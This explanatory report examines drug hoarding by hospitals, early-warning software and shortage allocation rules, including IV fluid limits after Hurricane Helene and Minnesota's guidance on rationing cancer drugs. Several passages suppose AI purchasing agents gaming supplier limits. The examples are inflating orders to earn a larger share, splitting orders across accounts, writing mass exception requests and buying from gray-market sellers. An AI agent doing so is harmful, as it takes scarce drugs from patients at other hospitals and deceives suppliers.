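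Hospitals were hoarding long before these products became common. Andrew Hantel, a cancer doctor at the University of Chicago, and colleagues (2019) sent a 19-question survey to 1,100 pharmacy managers and leaders who belonged to ASHP, and 719 replied. All the respondents had faced shortages in the previous year, about 70% had faced more than 50, and 81% reported hoarding. The university's account of the survey describes the 81% both as managers who had "experienced" hoarding and as managers who reported doing it. The figure doesn't show how much they bought or whether anyone else went without.

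Most respondents had less than a month's notice before running short of a drug. One in three said their hospital had no valid administrative mechanism for responding to shortages. More than a third of hospitals had rationed a drug in the past year, and they rarely told patients.

Rationing was more common at academic hospitals than at community hospitals, which is surprising if large institutions cope best with shortages. Academic hospitals may treat more patients who need the scarce drugs, or they may be more willing to call a decision rationing. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

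Curtis Haas, the pharmacy director who promised to stop hoarding if his readers did, explains in Pharmacy Times how his staff became good at hoarding. By January 2020, his health system's programmers had built tools that estimated how many days the stock of a drug would last, located every vial and projected how much the hospitals would need until the drug was due back. Staff then acted on "the earliest signs" of a shortage. They used the software's analysis but did the buying themselves, much as people do with the commercial products of 2026.

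Haas is "somewhat ashamed" of this and would rather pay manufacturers enough to keep supply reliable, but he asks, "What choice do we have?" He argues that hospitals that react slowly get nothing, so a pharmacist who holds back alone hurts his own patients without ending the practice. This is a fairly persuasive defense of one buyer, but it applies equally to every hospital, and a purchasing agent told to protect one hospital's patients could reach the same conclusion for all the drugs it monitors.

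He also applies the term "professional hoarders" to companies that stock up on a drug while it is plentiful and later charge hospitals a premium for access to it. Those reserves are closer to buffer stocks than to hoards, at least if the companies stop buying once supply tightens.

### The argument against early warnings

Wosińska argues that early warnings speed up shortages. The software reads signals such as a bad inspection, a discontinued product or a sudden order limit at any wholesaler. A hospital can't tell from these signals how long the disruption will last, and the drug is cheap, so it orders more at once. Whoever orders first has the advantage, which creates demand for the faster alerts that vendors supply.

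The extra orders then use up stock that would have kept patients supplied while the FDA looked for a solution. Wosińska testified in October 2025 that when hospitals stockpile on advance notice, the FDA "has much less time to try to fix the problem" (HFMA, *Senate committee examines ways to strengthen the supply chain for hospital drugs*, 2025). The shortage arrives sooner, and the agency might have prevented it with more time.

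Suppose a drug factory closes when wholesalers hold 60 days' supply and each hospital holds 12, and the FDA needs 45 days to bring in imports. If everyone orders as usual, the imports arrive with 15 days of wholesale stock left. But if half the hospitals get an alert and triple their orders, the wholesalers run out on day 30. The other hospitals use up their shelves by day 42 and have none of the drug for three days, while the hospitals that got the alert have each received an extra 60 days' supply.

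However, if every hospital gets the alert and wholesalers fill all orders evenly, no hospital runs out before the imports arrive. Wholesale stock then lasts only 20 days, but it has moved to the hospitals' shelves, where it lasts until day 72. The harm in this example therefore comes from only some hospitals getting the alert.

This seems to be a reason to give everyone the same software, though Wosińska doubts that small clinics would keep up even then. Stock is also harder to move to an unexpected outbreak or a busy cancer clinic from hospital shelves than from a wholesaler.

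Wosińska also describes a slower effect of alerts in her written answers to the Senate committee. A hospital that trusts its alerts can keep buying from the cheapest manufacturer, however unreliable, and rush to stock up when something goes wrong. She would rather give buyers information in normal times about how reliable manufacturers are, and pay them to use it, because she expects hospitals to ignore the information without such payments.

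### Purchases after a reported problem

In the United States, purchases of affected drugs fell on average after a supply problem became public. They would be expected to rise if warnings usually set off a successful rush to buy. *Drug Shortages Prior to and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Kim, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2024) followed 571 drugs covered by 731 FDA or ASHP reports between 2017 and 2021. The reports included recalls and discontinued products as well as expected shortages.

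Purchases were 5.1% lower in the three months after a report than in the three months before it (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 8.2% lower). In the three months after that, they were 7.0% below the pre-report level, though this estimate was less certain. An earlier study by the research organization RAND, covering 2016 to 2019, found that purchases fell 8.4% in the first quarter after a report.

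This is evidence that a typical warning does not lead to a nationwide surge in deliveries. It is weaker evidence against hoarding, because the data record deliveries, not orders. Hospitals could have tripled their orders and still received 5% less.

If well-informed hospitals stock up before the official report, their purchases raise the baseline for the comparison. Suppose they normally buy 300 units a quarter but buy 360 in the quarter before the report. When they go back to 300, purchases fall by 17% even if no factory has lost any production. Wosińska worries mainly about the period before the report, which the study was not designed to examine.

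The IQVIA Institute, by contrast, found that supply to providers tends to rise steeply after a shortage announcement. The two findings may be compatible. Recalls and discontinuations made up 68% of the reports in Kim and colleagues' study, and a three-month average can hide a two-week rush.

Most reports were not followed by a severe loss of supply. After adjusting for differences between drugs, the researchers estimated that purchases fell by at least a third within six months of 13.7% of reports, compared with 4.1% of similar periods for drugs without a report. Reports were less informative for injected drugs, for which a report was associated with 1.9 times the odds of such a fall, compared with 5.4 times for oral drugs.

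Six out of seven reports were not followed by a large fall in purchases, which doesn't fit a simple claim that warnings cause the shortages they predict. But a one-in-seven chance of such a fall is still enough to make a cautious buyer order more of a $3 drug. An agent that did so after every report would usually end up with stock its hospital didn't need.

### Three Canadian shortages

*Early observations of Tier-3 drug shortages on purchasing trends across Canada* (Santhireswaran, Chu and colleagues, 2023) examined purchases of three drugs after Health Canada issued its most serious kind of shortage notice, Tier 3. This tier is reserved for shortages that could do the most harm and for which there is no alternative treatment. The researchers expected purchases to decline gradually. The table compares purchases after each shortage began with the same period a year earlier.

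| Drug | Reported cause | First month | First 3 months | First 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydralazine | Higher demand | +15.5% | +10.2% | +9.6% |
| Sarilumab | Production delay | +25.2% | +45.1% | +39.2% |
| Medroxyprogesterone | Manufacturing problems | +14.9% | +6.8% | −3.1% |

Purchases of hydralazine, a drug for high blood pressure, were already growing when the shortage began in August 2019, and the trend did not change significantly afterward. Higher demand caused the shortage, so the extra purchases may have led to it rather than resulted from it. The shortage was of a solution, but the purchase figures, at about three million units a month, may include tablets.

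The sarilumab figures are even weaker evidence about hoarding. The shortage of this arthritis drug began on March 3, 2020, and ended two days later, so it can hardly explain six months of higher purchases. Canada had been buying an average of only 626 units a month, and purchases had been rising for years.

Medroxyprogesterone, a contraceptive injection, comes closest to the pattern that hoarding would produce. Purchases rose in July 2021, the first month of the shortage, but were below the previous year's level over the full six months. The downward shift was statistically significant (p = 0.037). The national totals fit two explanations. Buyers may have stocked up and then needed less, or manufacturers may have shipped from reserves until those ran low, since Canada's main measure for Tier 3 drugs is to require manufacturers to hold a buffer stock.

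Three drugs are too few to answer the question, and the researchers chose these because they were the only ones of 17 with enough data. Still, the figures show that purchases don't always fall immediately after a serious shortage notice.

### Warning regulators and warning buyers

Since 2012, US manufacturers have had to report problems that could lead to a shortage to the FDA. Lee, Lee, Shin and Krishnan found in *Alleviating Drug Shortages* (2021) that this requirement eased shortages. Wosińska agrees that reporting to the FDA helps, though their result seems at first to contradict her. In her Brookings paper, she credits reforms in 2011 and 2012 with giving the agency enough information to coordinate a response.

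The same news can have opposite effects because regulators and hospitals have different options. The FDA can allow imports, extend expiry dates or help another manufacturer open a production line, all of which make more of the drug available. A hospital that buys more of the existing supply leaves less for others.

The two kinds of warning overlap because the FDA publishes shortages that manufacturers report to it, so buyers eventually hear of them too. If Lee and her co-authors are right, any hoarding that followed did not cancel the benefit of telling the regulator. But their finding can't show what happens when commercial software warns some hospitals weeks before the FDA's public list does. In *Battling Drug Shortages*, Premier promises early warnings to both its members and the government. Members could therefore start buying just as officials start looking for more supply.

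Hospitals can also respond to a warning by conserving the drug, as many cancer centers did in 2026, which makes the supply last longer for everyone. A purchasing agent that can only place orders can't conserve drugs. Connecting the agent to the people who manage treatment would make an early alert less dangerous.

Some warnings hardly affect other hospitals. Okafor describes working at a Nigerian hospital in 2021 when a patient with severe preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, needed magnesium sulfate. The hospital had none, nearby pharmacies were closed, and the patient died. Software that warned a hospital when its own stock was nearly gone could prevent such a death, and if suppliers had the drug, a normal order would be enough.

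Wholesalers can use warnings too. Appezzato (2026) writes in *Inside Cencora's Approach to AI-Driven Demand Sensing* that Cencora's AI compares forecasts with customers' ordering patterns to flag shifts in demand early. A wholesaler that noticed many hospitals raising their orders after an inspection notice could limit sales before the fastest buyers bought up its stock.

### Whether an agent has hoarded medicines

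As of December 2026, there is no documented case of an autonomous purchasing agent hoarding medicines. The documented hoarding cases involve people, some of whom used software to decide when to buy. This is only somewhat reassuring, because few hospitals seem to let software buy scarce drugs unsupervised, and wholesalers may not be able to tell whether a pharmacist or a program chose the size of a large order.

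A hospital could create such an agent by connecting two kinds of product that already exist. Suppose the hospital in the running example lets its alert software raise the reorder target from 170 vials to 600 (60 days' use) whenever the predicted risk passes a threshold. The hospital has 120 vials on the shelf when the inspection notice pushes the predicted risk past that threshold, so the system orders 480. This requires neither a language model nor a decision by anyone at the hospital to hoard.

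## How suppliers divided intravenous fluids after Hurricane Helene

A purchasing agent may order more than a supplier will sell it. In October 2024, nearly every maker of intravenous (IV) fluids for US hospitals limited what each customer could buy. Hospitals use these bags of sterile salt or sugar solution to hydrate patients and to deliver drugs into a vein. Suppliers can set such limits in several ways, and each leaves a determined buyer a different way to get more than its share.

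### The flood and the first limits

In late September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded Baxter's North Cove plant in Marion, North Carolina. The plant made about 60% of the IV solutions used in the United States, or 1.5 million bags a day, according to the American Hospital Association's *Baxter to Increase Allocations for IV Solution Supplies to Hospitals* (2024). It also made fluid for peritoneal dialysis, a treatment for kidney failure.

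Baxter announced on September 29 that it had stopped production. According to a supply chain manager at Duke University Health System, the company then paused shipments for 48 hours to count its stock (HFMA, *Supply chain challenges could mount for hospitals amid extensive hurricane damage*, 2024). By October 3 Baxter had limited what each customer could order, partly to "help limit stockpiling". It based the limits on past purchases, medical necessity, and current and expected inventory (DCAT Value Chain Insights, *Baxter Provides Update on North Carolina Mfg Facility Damaged by Hurricane Helene*, 2024).

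At first, hospitals that bought directly from Baxter could get 40% of their usual amount of the most-used fluids, while distributors could get 10%. On October 9 Baxter raised both limits to 60% and gave designated children's hospitals 100%. The 60% limits lasted until late November. In December, Baxter (2024) planned to restore most critical IV products to 100% by the end of the year, helped by imports from nine of its plants abroad and elsewhere in its network. By mid-February production was back to its level before the storm, but Baxter (2025) kept some limits while it rebuilt its inventory. According to Baxter's *Hurricane Helene Summary* (2025), it had lifted them for virtually all of the plant's IV products by May 13, more than seven months after the flood.

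Other companies imposed limits even though the storm had not damaged their plants. BD (2024), which sells fluids made by Fresenius Kabi, gave first priority to existing customers with a forecast on file, then to existing customers who wanted more than usual. It put one-off orders on hold and asked its distributors to set limits too. HFMA reports that by October 7 virtually all suppliers were rationing fluids and turning away new customers. Most hospitals use only one of the four major suppliers, according to a presentation posted by the National Academies, so a hospital that relied on Baxter could buy fluids from almost no one else.

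The limits spread to Canada as a precaution. Fresenius Kabi Canada's *IV Solutions Allocation Notice* (2024) capped contract customers at 100% to 125% of their past monthly demand, depending on the product. Caps at this level let hospitals buy their usual amounts but prevent a sudden rush of orders. The hospital in the running example uses about 300 vials a month. A 125% cap would limit it to 375, so its agent could not get 600 on the morning of the inspection notice.

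### How hospitals made the fluid last

A hospital that gets 60% of its usual supply must eventually cut its use by 40%, unless it has a large reserve or another supplier. The University of Utah Hospital cut its use by nearly that much after it began conserving fluid on October 1. *Resource management and clinical outcomes during a national intravenous fluid shortage* (Johnson, Fox and colleagues, 2026) compared nearly 16,000 admissions in the three months before and after that date. After adjustment for differences between patients, use fell from 5.5 bags per admission to 3.5, or 36%. Staff gave patients drinks instead of drips where they could, removed fluids that electronic order forms had selected by default, and let some bags hang for up to 96 hours.

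The odds of acute kidney injury rose slightly (odds ratio 1.1, 95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.3), but deaths, dialysis and transfers to intensive care did not change significantly. This was a before-and-after comparison at one hospital, so other changes that autumn could have affected the results. Still, it suggests that much of the fluid hospitals normally use is not essential.

Children's intensive care units adopted similar conservation guidelines, but *Post-hurricane fluid conservation measures fail to reduce IV fluid use* found no reduction in fluid use among critically ill children. Baxter's decision to give children's hospitals their full supply therefore looks sensible.

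### Whether the limits prevented hoarding

Jared Ross, an emergency physician, argued in MDLinx's *There’s a national IV shortage that could affect you, too* that hoarding and panic buying had significantly worsened the shortage. This is one doctor's impression, and there seems to be no study of individual hospitals' stocks that could settle the question.

In Premier's survey of 257 providers, *More than 86 percent of providers experiencing shortages of IV fluids*, published on October 10, about 54% had 10 days or less of fluid on hand, compared with a more typical 15 to 22 days. This is indirect evidence that most hospitals had not managed to stockpile, since stockpiling would have raised their stocks. The limits Baxter imposed within days of the flood probably prevented it, but no one knows how many hospitals would have tried.

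The survey also found that 88% of providers were receiving less than half of what they ordered. Even a hospital that ordered only its usual amount would have received less than half while Baxter was shipping 40% of normal amounts to direct customers and 10% to distributors, so this finding doesn't show that providers were inflating their orders.

Shortages affected providers of all sizes, but those with 25 or fewer beds were more likely than others to receive nothing. The 10% limit on distributors may partly explain this, if small hospitals were less likely to buy directly from Baxter. Hospital doctors interviewed for *The impact on healthcare facilities of the 2024 IV fluids shortage* (Gorgens, Alshadad and colleagues, 2026) also worried that smaller hospitals had suffered more. The study had only 17 survey responses and six interviews, and most respondents worked at large urban hospitals.

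One of the doctors feared that some hospitals were cancelling fairly urgent procedures while others carried on "full tilt". The limits did nothing to prevent this, because each company divided only its own supply among its own customers. A hospital that bought from Baxter might get 60% of its usual fluid while a nearby hospital with a different supplier got its full usual amount.

### Three ways to divide the same supply

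Suppose a supplier normally ships 1,000 bags of saline a day to three hospitals but now has only 600. One of the three, a small hospital, needs more than usual because it has taken in patients from a flooded hospital nearby. "Urgent" bags are for patients who can't safely wait or go without.

| Bags per day | Large hospital | Medium hospital | Small hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual purchases | 600 | 300 | 100 |
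| Wanted now | 560 | 300 | 140 |
| Urgent | 280 | 200 | 120 |
| Received under history-based allocation | 360 | 180 | 60 |
| Received under uniform allocation | 230 | 230 | 140 |
| Received under need-based allocation | 280 | 200 | 120 |

History-based allocation gives each hospital 60% of its usual purchases. The large hospital has 80 bags left for operations that could wait, while the medium one is 20 bags short of its urgent needs and the small one is 60 short.

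Uniform allocation gives every buyer an equal share, except that no one gets more than it ordered. An equal share is 200 bags. The small hospital wants only 140, so the two larger hospitals split the other 60 and get 230 each. This leaves the large hospital 50 bags short of what it urgently needs, since it has the same limit as a hospital half its size.

Need-based allocation covers all the urgent uses, but only because the supplier in this example somehow knows what they are.

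### Buying now to earn a larger share later

Under history-based allocation, a hospital can't get more bags by inflating its order during the shortage, as it could if the supplier divided them in proportion to orders. If the purchase record ends before the flood, the large hospital gets 360 bags whether it orders 560 or 5,600. Cachon and Lariviere show that buyers order exactly the amount they want when shares are fixed this way.

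Problems arise when current purchases count toward the next allocation. Car makers call this system turn-and-earn because a dealer earns the right to another car by selling (or "turning") one. Lee and colleagues had suggested that allocating by past sales could reduce gaming during shortages, but Cachon and Lariviere find that buyers still behave strategically before the shortage.

Their model has one supplier, two identical retailers and two periods. The price is fixed, and the supplier can make $K$ units per period. The retailers sell in separate markets, so they compete only for supply. Demand is low in the first period, but everyone knows there is a probability $\phi$ that it will be high in the second. If the first retailer sells $q_1$ units in the first period and the second sells a smaller amount, $q_2$, their guaranteed supplies in the second period are

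$$\frac{K+(q_1-q_2)}{2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{K-(q_1-q_2)}{2}.$$

Each extra unit sold now therefore earns half a unit later. The first few extra units cost the retailer almost nothing, because a small change in sales hardly affects profit when sales are already at their most profitable level. Both retailers therefore sell more than they otherwise would. If high demand would lead them to want $D$ units in total, and the supplier has enough spare capacity in the first period, each sells an extra

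$$\frac{\phi}{4}\,(D-K)$$

units. With a 50% chance that they will want 1,000 units when only 600 are available, each sells 50 extra.

Because both do this, neither gets a larger share. At a given price and capacity, the retailers never earn more than they would under fixed shares, and sometimes earn less. The supplier may still prefer turn-and-earn because it sells more when demand is low. In Cachon and Lariviere's numerical examples, where the supplier also chose its price and capacity, its profit rose by more than 10% in ten of 36 cases. The retailers were better off in four, which can happen when the supplier builds more capacity or charges less.

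As in the platinum example, the large hospital could raise its share by buying extra during the period the supplier uses to set shares. But if all three hospitals bought a third more in that period, they would still get 360, 180 and 60 bags, and 333 extra bags a day would have gone into their storerooms.

Hospitals may have an even stronger reason to buy early than the retailers in the model, whose shares depend on their sales to customers. When those retailers can store goods and supply is tight in both periods, turn-and-earn makes them sell more and store less. But a fluid supplier that bases shares on purchases gives a hospital the same credit for a bag it stores as for one it uses, and the hospital still has the stored bag when a shortage comes. An agent that learned how its supplier set shares could find it worthwhile to order slightly too much of any compact drug every week, even when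 no shortage is expected.

Cachon and Lariviere also raise the possibility that a large buyer's advantage becomes permanent, because a retailer can't sell what it doesn't have. The small hospital wants 140 bags but can buy only 60. If the supplier updates its records during the shortage, it will list the hospital as a customer that buys 60 bags. Small clinics had a similar problem with platinum drugs in 2023.

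### Equal shares and honest orders

Uniform allocation avoids these problems because past purchases don't count. In theory, it also makes honest ordering the best strategy. The large hospital gets 230 bags if it orders 230 or more, and fewer if it orders less. The small hospital gets everything it asks for. *Obvious manipulations, consistency, and the uniform rule* (2024) describes the general result that no buyer can gain by misreporting what it wants, which underlies what Lariviere and Cachon found for retailers.

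People often don't order their true demand under uniform allocation, even though in theory doing so serves them best. *Ordering behavior and the impact of allocation mechanisms* reports an experiment that compared uniform allocation with pro rata allocation and a linear rule, which subtracts the same amount from every order. According to the Zaragoza Logistics Center, participants ordered their true demand 45% of the time under uniform allocation and less than 10% of the time under the other two. A purchasing agent might order honestly more often than people did under uniform allocation, since honesty is also in its own interest there.

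The theory assumes that each buyer has one ideal quantity and doesn't care how much the others get. Liu (2012), in *Equilibrium Analysis of Capacity Allocation with Demand Competition*, shows that two retailers may not order honestly when they compete for the same customers. The smaller one may order half the supply, more than it would otherwise want, to leave its rival with less to sell. Two hospitals competing for the same profitable surgery patients might have a similar motive.

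Uniform allocation removes the reason for shortage gaming but still lets buyers hoard up to an equal share, because an honest order may include a stockpile. Suppose the small hospital fears that the shortage will get worse and wants 60 bags a day for its storeroom as well as 140 for patients. It honestly orders 200. Each hospital then gets 200, and the large one is 80 bags short of what it urgently needs.

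It also gives large buyers a reason to pose as several small ones. If the large hospital registers two of its buildings as separate customers, the supplier has four accounts. The small hospital still gets 140 bags, and the other three accounts get about 153 each. The large hospital's total rises from 230 bags to 307, and the medium hospital's falls from 230 to 153.

Lariviere and Cachon prove that no rule that makes retailers order honestly can also maximise their total profit. The hospital example suggests why. Under uniform allocation, the two smaller hospitals get 50 more bags than they urgently need, and the large one gets 50 too few. To move those bags to the large hospital, the supplier would have to know how urgently each hospital needed them, but if it asked, every hospital would have a reason to exaggerate.

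### Checking what patients need

Baxter based its limits partly on need. It gave children's hospitals a full supply and, by mid-December, had approved hundreds of requests for extra fluid for newborns and children. According to a letter from Baxter in January 2025, the company first restored core fluids and the products most critical to patients, then considered customers' usage and whether substitutes existed.

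A supplier can easily check whether a customer is a children's hospital, and a general hospital can't easily pose as one. But hospital type is a crude measure of need, since a newborn in a general hospital may need fluid just as badly. Someone then has to request an exception, and the supplier has to decide whether to grant it.

Peritoneal dialysis fluid was allocated more nearly by patient. Shipments went mainly to people already on the treatment, who were told to expect 50% to 90% of their usual fluid, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Baxter aims to import 18K tons of product*. Baxter also worked with doctors to limit new patients to children. This protected patients who already depended on the fluid, but adults whose kidneys failed in October had to find another treatment or wait.

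Urgency is harder to verify for ordinary saline. Suppose the supplier divides its 600 bags in proportion to each hospital's reported urgent need, and the large hospital reports needing 400 bags instead of 280. It gets 333, the medium hospital gets 167, and the small one gets 100. This is shortage gaming again, with inflated patient numbers instead of inflated orders. A language model could write hundreds of plausible exception requests in the time a pharmacist takes to write one, and these could soon overwhelm a supplier that relied on written explanations.

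Hospital records would be better evidence. The University of Utah built a dashboard that tracked its fluid supply and use in real time, and a supplier or auditor could check a hospital's claims against such data. But a supplier that measured need by the number of bags used would penalise hospitals that conserved fluids. Utah cut its use by 36%, so it would appear to need much less than a similar hospital that had changed nothing. The supplier could avoid this by counting patients by diagnosis, but it would need more detailed records, which hospitals may be reluctant to share.

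### Spreading orders over several suppliers

A purchasing agent that reaches its limit at one supplier can try others. This would have achieved little in October 2024, because companies were turning away new customers and holding one-off orders. In Gorgens and colleagues' survey, most hospitals with a backup vendor got some extra fluid from it, but none got enough to end its shortage.

A forward-looking agent would therefore prepare before a shortage, perhaps by placing small regular orders with all four major suppliers so that each had a record of the hospital as a customer. If the hospital's total purchases stayed the same, this would be sensible protection against the loss of one factory. But if the agent bought more in total than the hospital used, several companies would have purchase records for the same patients, and each company's limit would look reasonable on its own.

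Uniform allocation is even easier to exploit in this way, because a hospital with accounts at three wholesalers can claim three equal shares without any purchase history. Under need-based allocation, an agent could report the same patient to two suppliers, who could detect this only by comparing records.

Limits on each order are the weakest kind. BD sold empty fluid bags on a first-come, first-served basis, with a maximum of 1,000 per purchase order. Unless BD also checked each customer's total, an agent that wanted 5,000 bags could send five orders within a second, before a human buyer could fill in one.

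Supplier limits also don't apply to the gray market. HFMA reports that unauthorized sellers had offered fluids at steep markups to more than 40% of the providers in Premier's survey. An agent instructed never to run out, with a large enough budget and no list of approved sellers, might buy these fluids even though a pharmacist might worry about where they came from.

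## Rules for deciding which patients receive a scarce cancer drug

Supplier limits determine how much of a scarce drug a hospital gets, and the hospital then has to choose which patients get it. A patient-allocation protocol is a written rule for making that choice. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Recommendations for Ethical Allocation of Oncology Medications in Shortage* (2026) sets out one for cancer drugs. The state issued the recommendations on August 17 with advice from a panel of physicians, pharmacists, ethicists and department staff, citing critical shortages of carboplatin, ifosfamide and other cancer drugs in recent years. The recommendations are not legally binding. They matter for purchasing because they also cover what a hospital should do for patients at other hospitals.

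### Making the drug last

The department sorts shortages into three tiers by how much risk a hospital's coping measures pose to patients. In the mildest tier, where the risk is very low, pharmacists split vials and round doses down, and doctors may switch patients to a treatment that works about equally well. In a moderate shortage, doctors can use alternatives with more side effects or less certain results, and reserve the drug for patients they hope to cure. The hospital chooses among people who need the drug only in a critical shortage, when some patients are bound to face a serious risk of harm. The tiers come from ASPR TRACIE's *Medical Product Shortage Framework* (2026), a draft by a federal service that advises hospitals on emergencies.

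A hospital should therefore conserve the drug, substitute others and adapt treatment plans before it rations. Suppose the hospital in the running example, which has 120 vials and uses 10 a day, cuts its use by 15% by rounding doses and avoiding waste, then switches a quarter of the remaining use to other drugs. It now uses 6.4 vials a day, so its stock lasts almost 19 days instead of 12. This gains about as much time as an extra weekly order of 70 vials, without taking any from other hospitals. Sackett (2026) writes in *When the Drug Isn't Available* that oncology pharmacists can manage most shortages with such changes, and that the hardest cases are drugs with no reasonable alternative.

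### Choosing among patients

In a critical shortage, the Minnesota Department of Health wants hospitals to base the decision mainly on prognosis. Priority goes to patients who have no suitable substitute and whom the drug is likely to cure, keep alive or protect from serious progression. Patients do not get priority just because their treatment is meant to cure them. For example, some patients get chemotherapy after an operation that has probably already cured them. If the scarce drug would improve their chances only slightly, the hospital should consider saving it for someone who needs it more.

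Only substantial differences in prognosis count. A hospital might put a patient with an 80% chance of cure ahead of one with a 30% chance, but it should treat patients with 62% and 58% chances as equal. Minnesota rules out first come, first served as a tie-breaker between equal patients and doesn't name an alternative. The federal draft suggests a lottery.

Hospitals should also disregard race, religion, immigration status, ability to pay, and opinions about a patient's quality of life or value to society. Age and disability don't count in themselves, though doctors may consider age and physical condition when they estimate whether someone will survive the cancer. Residents of other states have the same claim to the drug as Minnesotans.

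Weight is harder to address because larger patients often need larger doses. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Recommendations for Ethical Allocation of Carboplatin and Cisplatin* (2023) excluded weight entirely. Under the 2026 version, a hospital may consider treating several smaller patients instead of one larger patient if all of them are seeking treatment now and more patients would survive as a result, but it may not turn away a larger patient to save the drug for smaller patients who might come later.

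Experts disagree on some of these rules. According to *Oncologists Face Serious Ethical Dilemmas Caused by Persistent Drug Shortages* (Kusterbeck, 2025), Julie Gralow of ASCO would give priority to children and young adults, among others. A hospital that followed her advice could rank two patients differently from one that followed Minnesota's.

### Patients already in treatment

Chemotherapy usually takes several doses over weeks or months, so a hospital that starts a new patient today may be unable to finish treating a current one. Under Minnesota's rules, the choice depends on the supply forecast. If more of the drug is likely to arrive, the hospital should consider starting new high-priority patients and relying on later deliveries to complete everyone's course. If not, it should first set aside enough for its current patients, while checking whether any of them are doing so badly on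 the drug that they should stop.

Suppose the hospital in the running example has 50 patients partway through treatment, who each need six more vials on average. Finishing their courses takes 300 vials, and the hospital has 120. Normal deliveries of 70 a week would cover the shortfall. If deliveries stopped, the hospital could finish only about 20 courses and should not start any new patients.

A purchasing agent might forecast deliveries better than a busy doctor. But an agent told to guarantee every current course would order 180 extra vials on the morning of the inspection notice. The order would be easy to defend because each vial would be for a named patient. If all ten hospitals around the depot did the same, they would order 1,800 extra vials, but the depot holds only 1,200.

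### What Minnesota asks of hospitals as buyers

Each hospital should use its own past use of the drug to set the stock levels that mark a low, moderate or severe shortage. The department leaves the numbers to the hospital. A hospital that uses 10 vials a day might call anything under 20 days' stock a moderate shortage and under 7 days a severe one.

The weakness of such a threshold is that it measures only the hospital's own stock. If the hospital had hoarded the drug by buying 600 vials before anyone else read the notice, it would have 72 days' supply and would stay out of the tier that requires careful use. It could keep giving the drug to patients with good substitutes while a nearby hospital turned away patients the drug could have cured.

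The department tries to prevent this by asking hospitals to share information, use a consistent framework and avoid offering different standards of care. Its measures for even the mildest tier include regional sharing. Hospitals should also, if they can, send the drug to hospitals with a much worse shortage.

The procedure for these transfers dates from the 2023 version. A hospital with a high-priority patient but no drug calls a regional coordinator, who looks for another hospital with stock. A group of experts, including ethicists, then reviews an anonymous summary of the case and decides whether to move the drug or the patient. The department prefers to move the drug, because travel requires money and effort from patients.

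None of this limits how much a hospital may order. An earlier framework for childhood cancer, by Yoram Unguru and colleagues in 2016, advised hospitals not to hoard by ordering more than they typically need, according to The ASCO Post's *Pediatric Oncology Groups Endorse Ethical Framework for Rationing Scarce Drugs*. In the running example, an agent could apply that rule without any medical knowledge, and it would order 70 vials instead of 600.

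The 2016 framework is weaker on sharing than Minnesota's approach. It says a hospital that lacks a drug should try to get it from another hospital or refer the patient there, rather than delay treatment or use an inferior one. The hospital has to search for the drug itself, whereas Minnesota provides a coordinator. Unguru had long considered sharing important. In *Out of Drugs*, a Pediatrics Nationwide article about a 2014 consensus statement, he suggests that cooperative arrangements between hospitals may be the most practical of its recommendations. Medical Xpress (2014) reported that the statement also called for work on what a hospital owes to patients outside the hospital. Minnesota's position on this is now that sharing should give all patients access, wherever they usually go for care.

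### Two hospitals, two fair decisions

Suppose a city hospital has enough of a drug for 20 courses of treatment and a rural hospital has enough for 5. The city hospital has 20 patients with advanced cancer, of whom 30% will be alive in five years with the drug and 28% with a good alternative. The rural hospital has 15 patients with a curable cancer for which the drug has no substitute. Of these patients, 80% will be alive in five years with the drug and 30% without it.

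| | No transfer | City hospital sends 10 courses |
|---|---|---|
| City patients who get the drug | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Rural patients who get the drug | 5 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Expected city survivors | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Expected rural survivors | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| Total | 13.0 | 17.8 |

Without a transfer, neither hospital has treated its own patients unfairly. The city hospital has enough of the drug for all its patients. The rural hospital's patients all have the same prognosis, so it holds a lottery, and ten of them don't get the drug. An auditor who checked each hospital separately would find no patient who had lost out to someone with a weaker claim at the same hospital. Yet about five more people die than if the city hospital had sent ten courses to the rural hospital.

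Better rationing inside the hospitals can't fix this. If the city hospital conscientiously switches ten patients to the alternative but keeps the drug, it has ten unused courses on its shelf and the rural hospital still has five. Conserving helps the rural hospital only if the city hospital sends the drug or orders less, leaving more at the wholesaler. (If its supplier sets limits by recent purchases, ordering less could also cost it part of its next allocation.)

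The city hospital has a reasonable argument for keeping some stock, since it may get curable patients of its own next month. But if it expects two such patients, it could switch two more patients to the alternative and still send ten courses.

The example also shows how purchasing can bring back the excluded factors. No Minnesota hospital is supposed to serve patients in order of arrival or favor those who can pay. But the city hospital may have more of the drug because it ordered first or could afford a reserve. "Stockpiling can work for institutions that can afford it," the oncologist Kevin Knopf told Kusterbeck. Patients at a poorer or slower hospital then go without the drug for reasons that no doctor would be allowed to use when choosing between patients.

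### Legal obstacles to moving the drug

Federal law makes it easier for a hospital to share drugs with its sister hospitals than with unaffiliated ones. The drug-tracing law requires documents when a drug changes owner, but it exempts transfers among hospitals under common control, according to the copy of the statute on CustomsMobile. It also exempts emergencies and intravenous fluids that replace salts or calories. A drug shortage counts as an emergency only if a public health emergency caused it. Hospitals could therefore share saline with unaffiliated neighbors after Hurricane Helene without tracing documents, but they generally needed documents to share cisplatin with them in 2023.

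One exemption fits Minnesota's procedure. TradeNetRx's *DSCSA compliant*, a vendor's guide to the law, quotes a provision that lets one pharmacy sell a drug to another without these documents if the sale is to fill a prescription for an identified patient. The rural hospital could use this exemption for its ten patients, but not to build a small reserve for patients who might come later. But Fox and Wynia (2024), in *How Should Critical Medications Be Rationed During Shortages?*, describe sending a drug for more than one patient as onerous and want Congress to change the law.

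A large health system avoids most of this trouble because it can move vials among its own sites. If the city and rural hospitals in the example had the same owner, the transfer would be routine. *When the Right Treatment Is Not on the Shelf*, a 2026 editorial in a cancer journal, recommends counting stock across the whole system instead of clinic by clinic, and warns that small practices and rural centers are less able to redistribute it.

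### How often hospitals follow such rules

There seem to be no published figures on how many Minnesota hospitals follow the recommendations or how many doses the coordinator has moved since 2023. National surveys suggest that formal rules were uncommon before the pandemic. Fox and Wynia report that in the 2018 survey in which most hospital pharmacists reported hoarding, 36% of hospitals had a standing committee on shortages. Only 13.3% had a committee that included a physician, and 2.8% had one that included an ethicist. Among the hospitals that had rationed a drug in the past year, just over half let the treating team choose patients without specific guidance.

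In the same survey, 55.4% of respondents said they coped partly by no longer sharing scarce drugs with other sites. Minnesota and Unguru recommend the opposite, and ASCO (2023) advises sharing drugs where possible and avoiding stockpiling.

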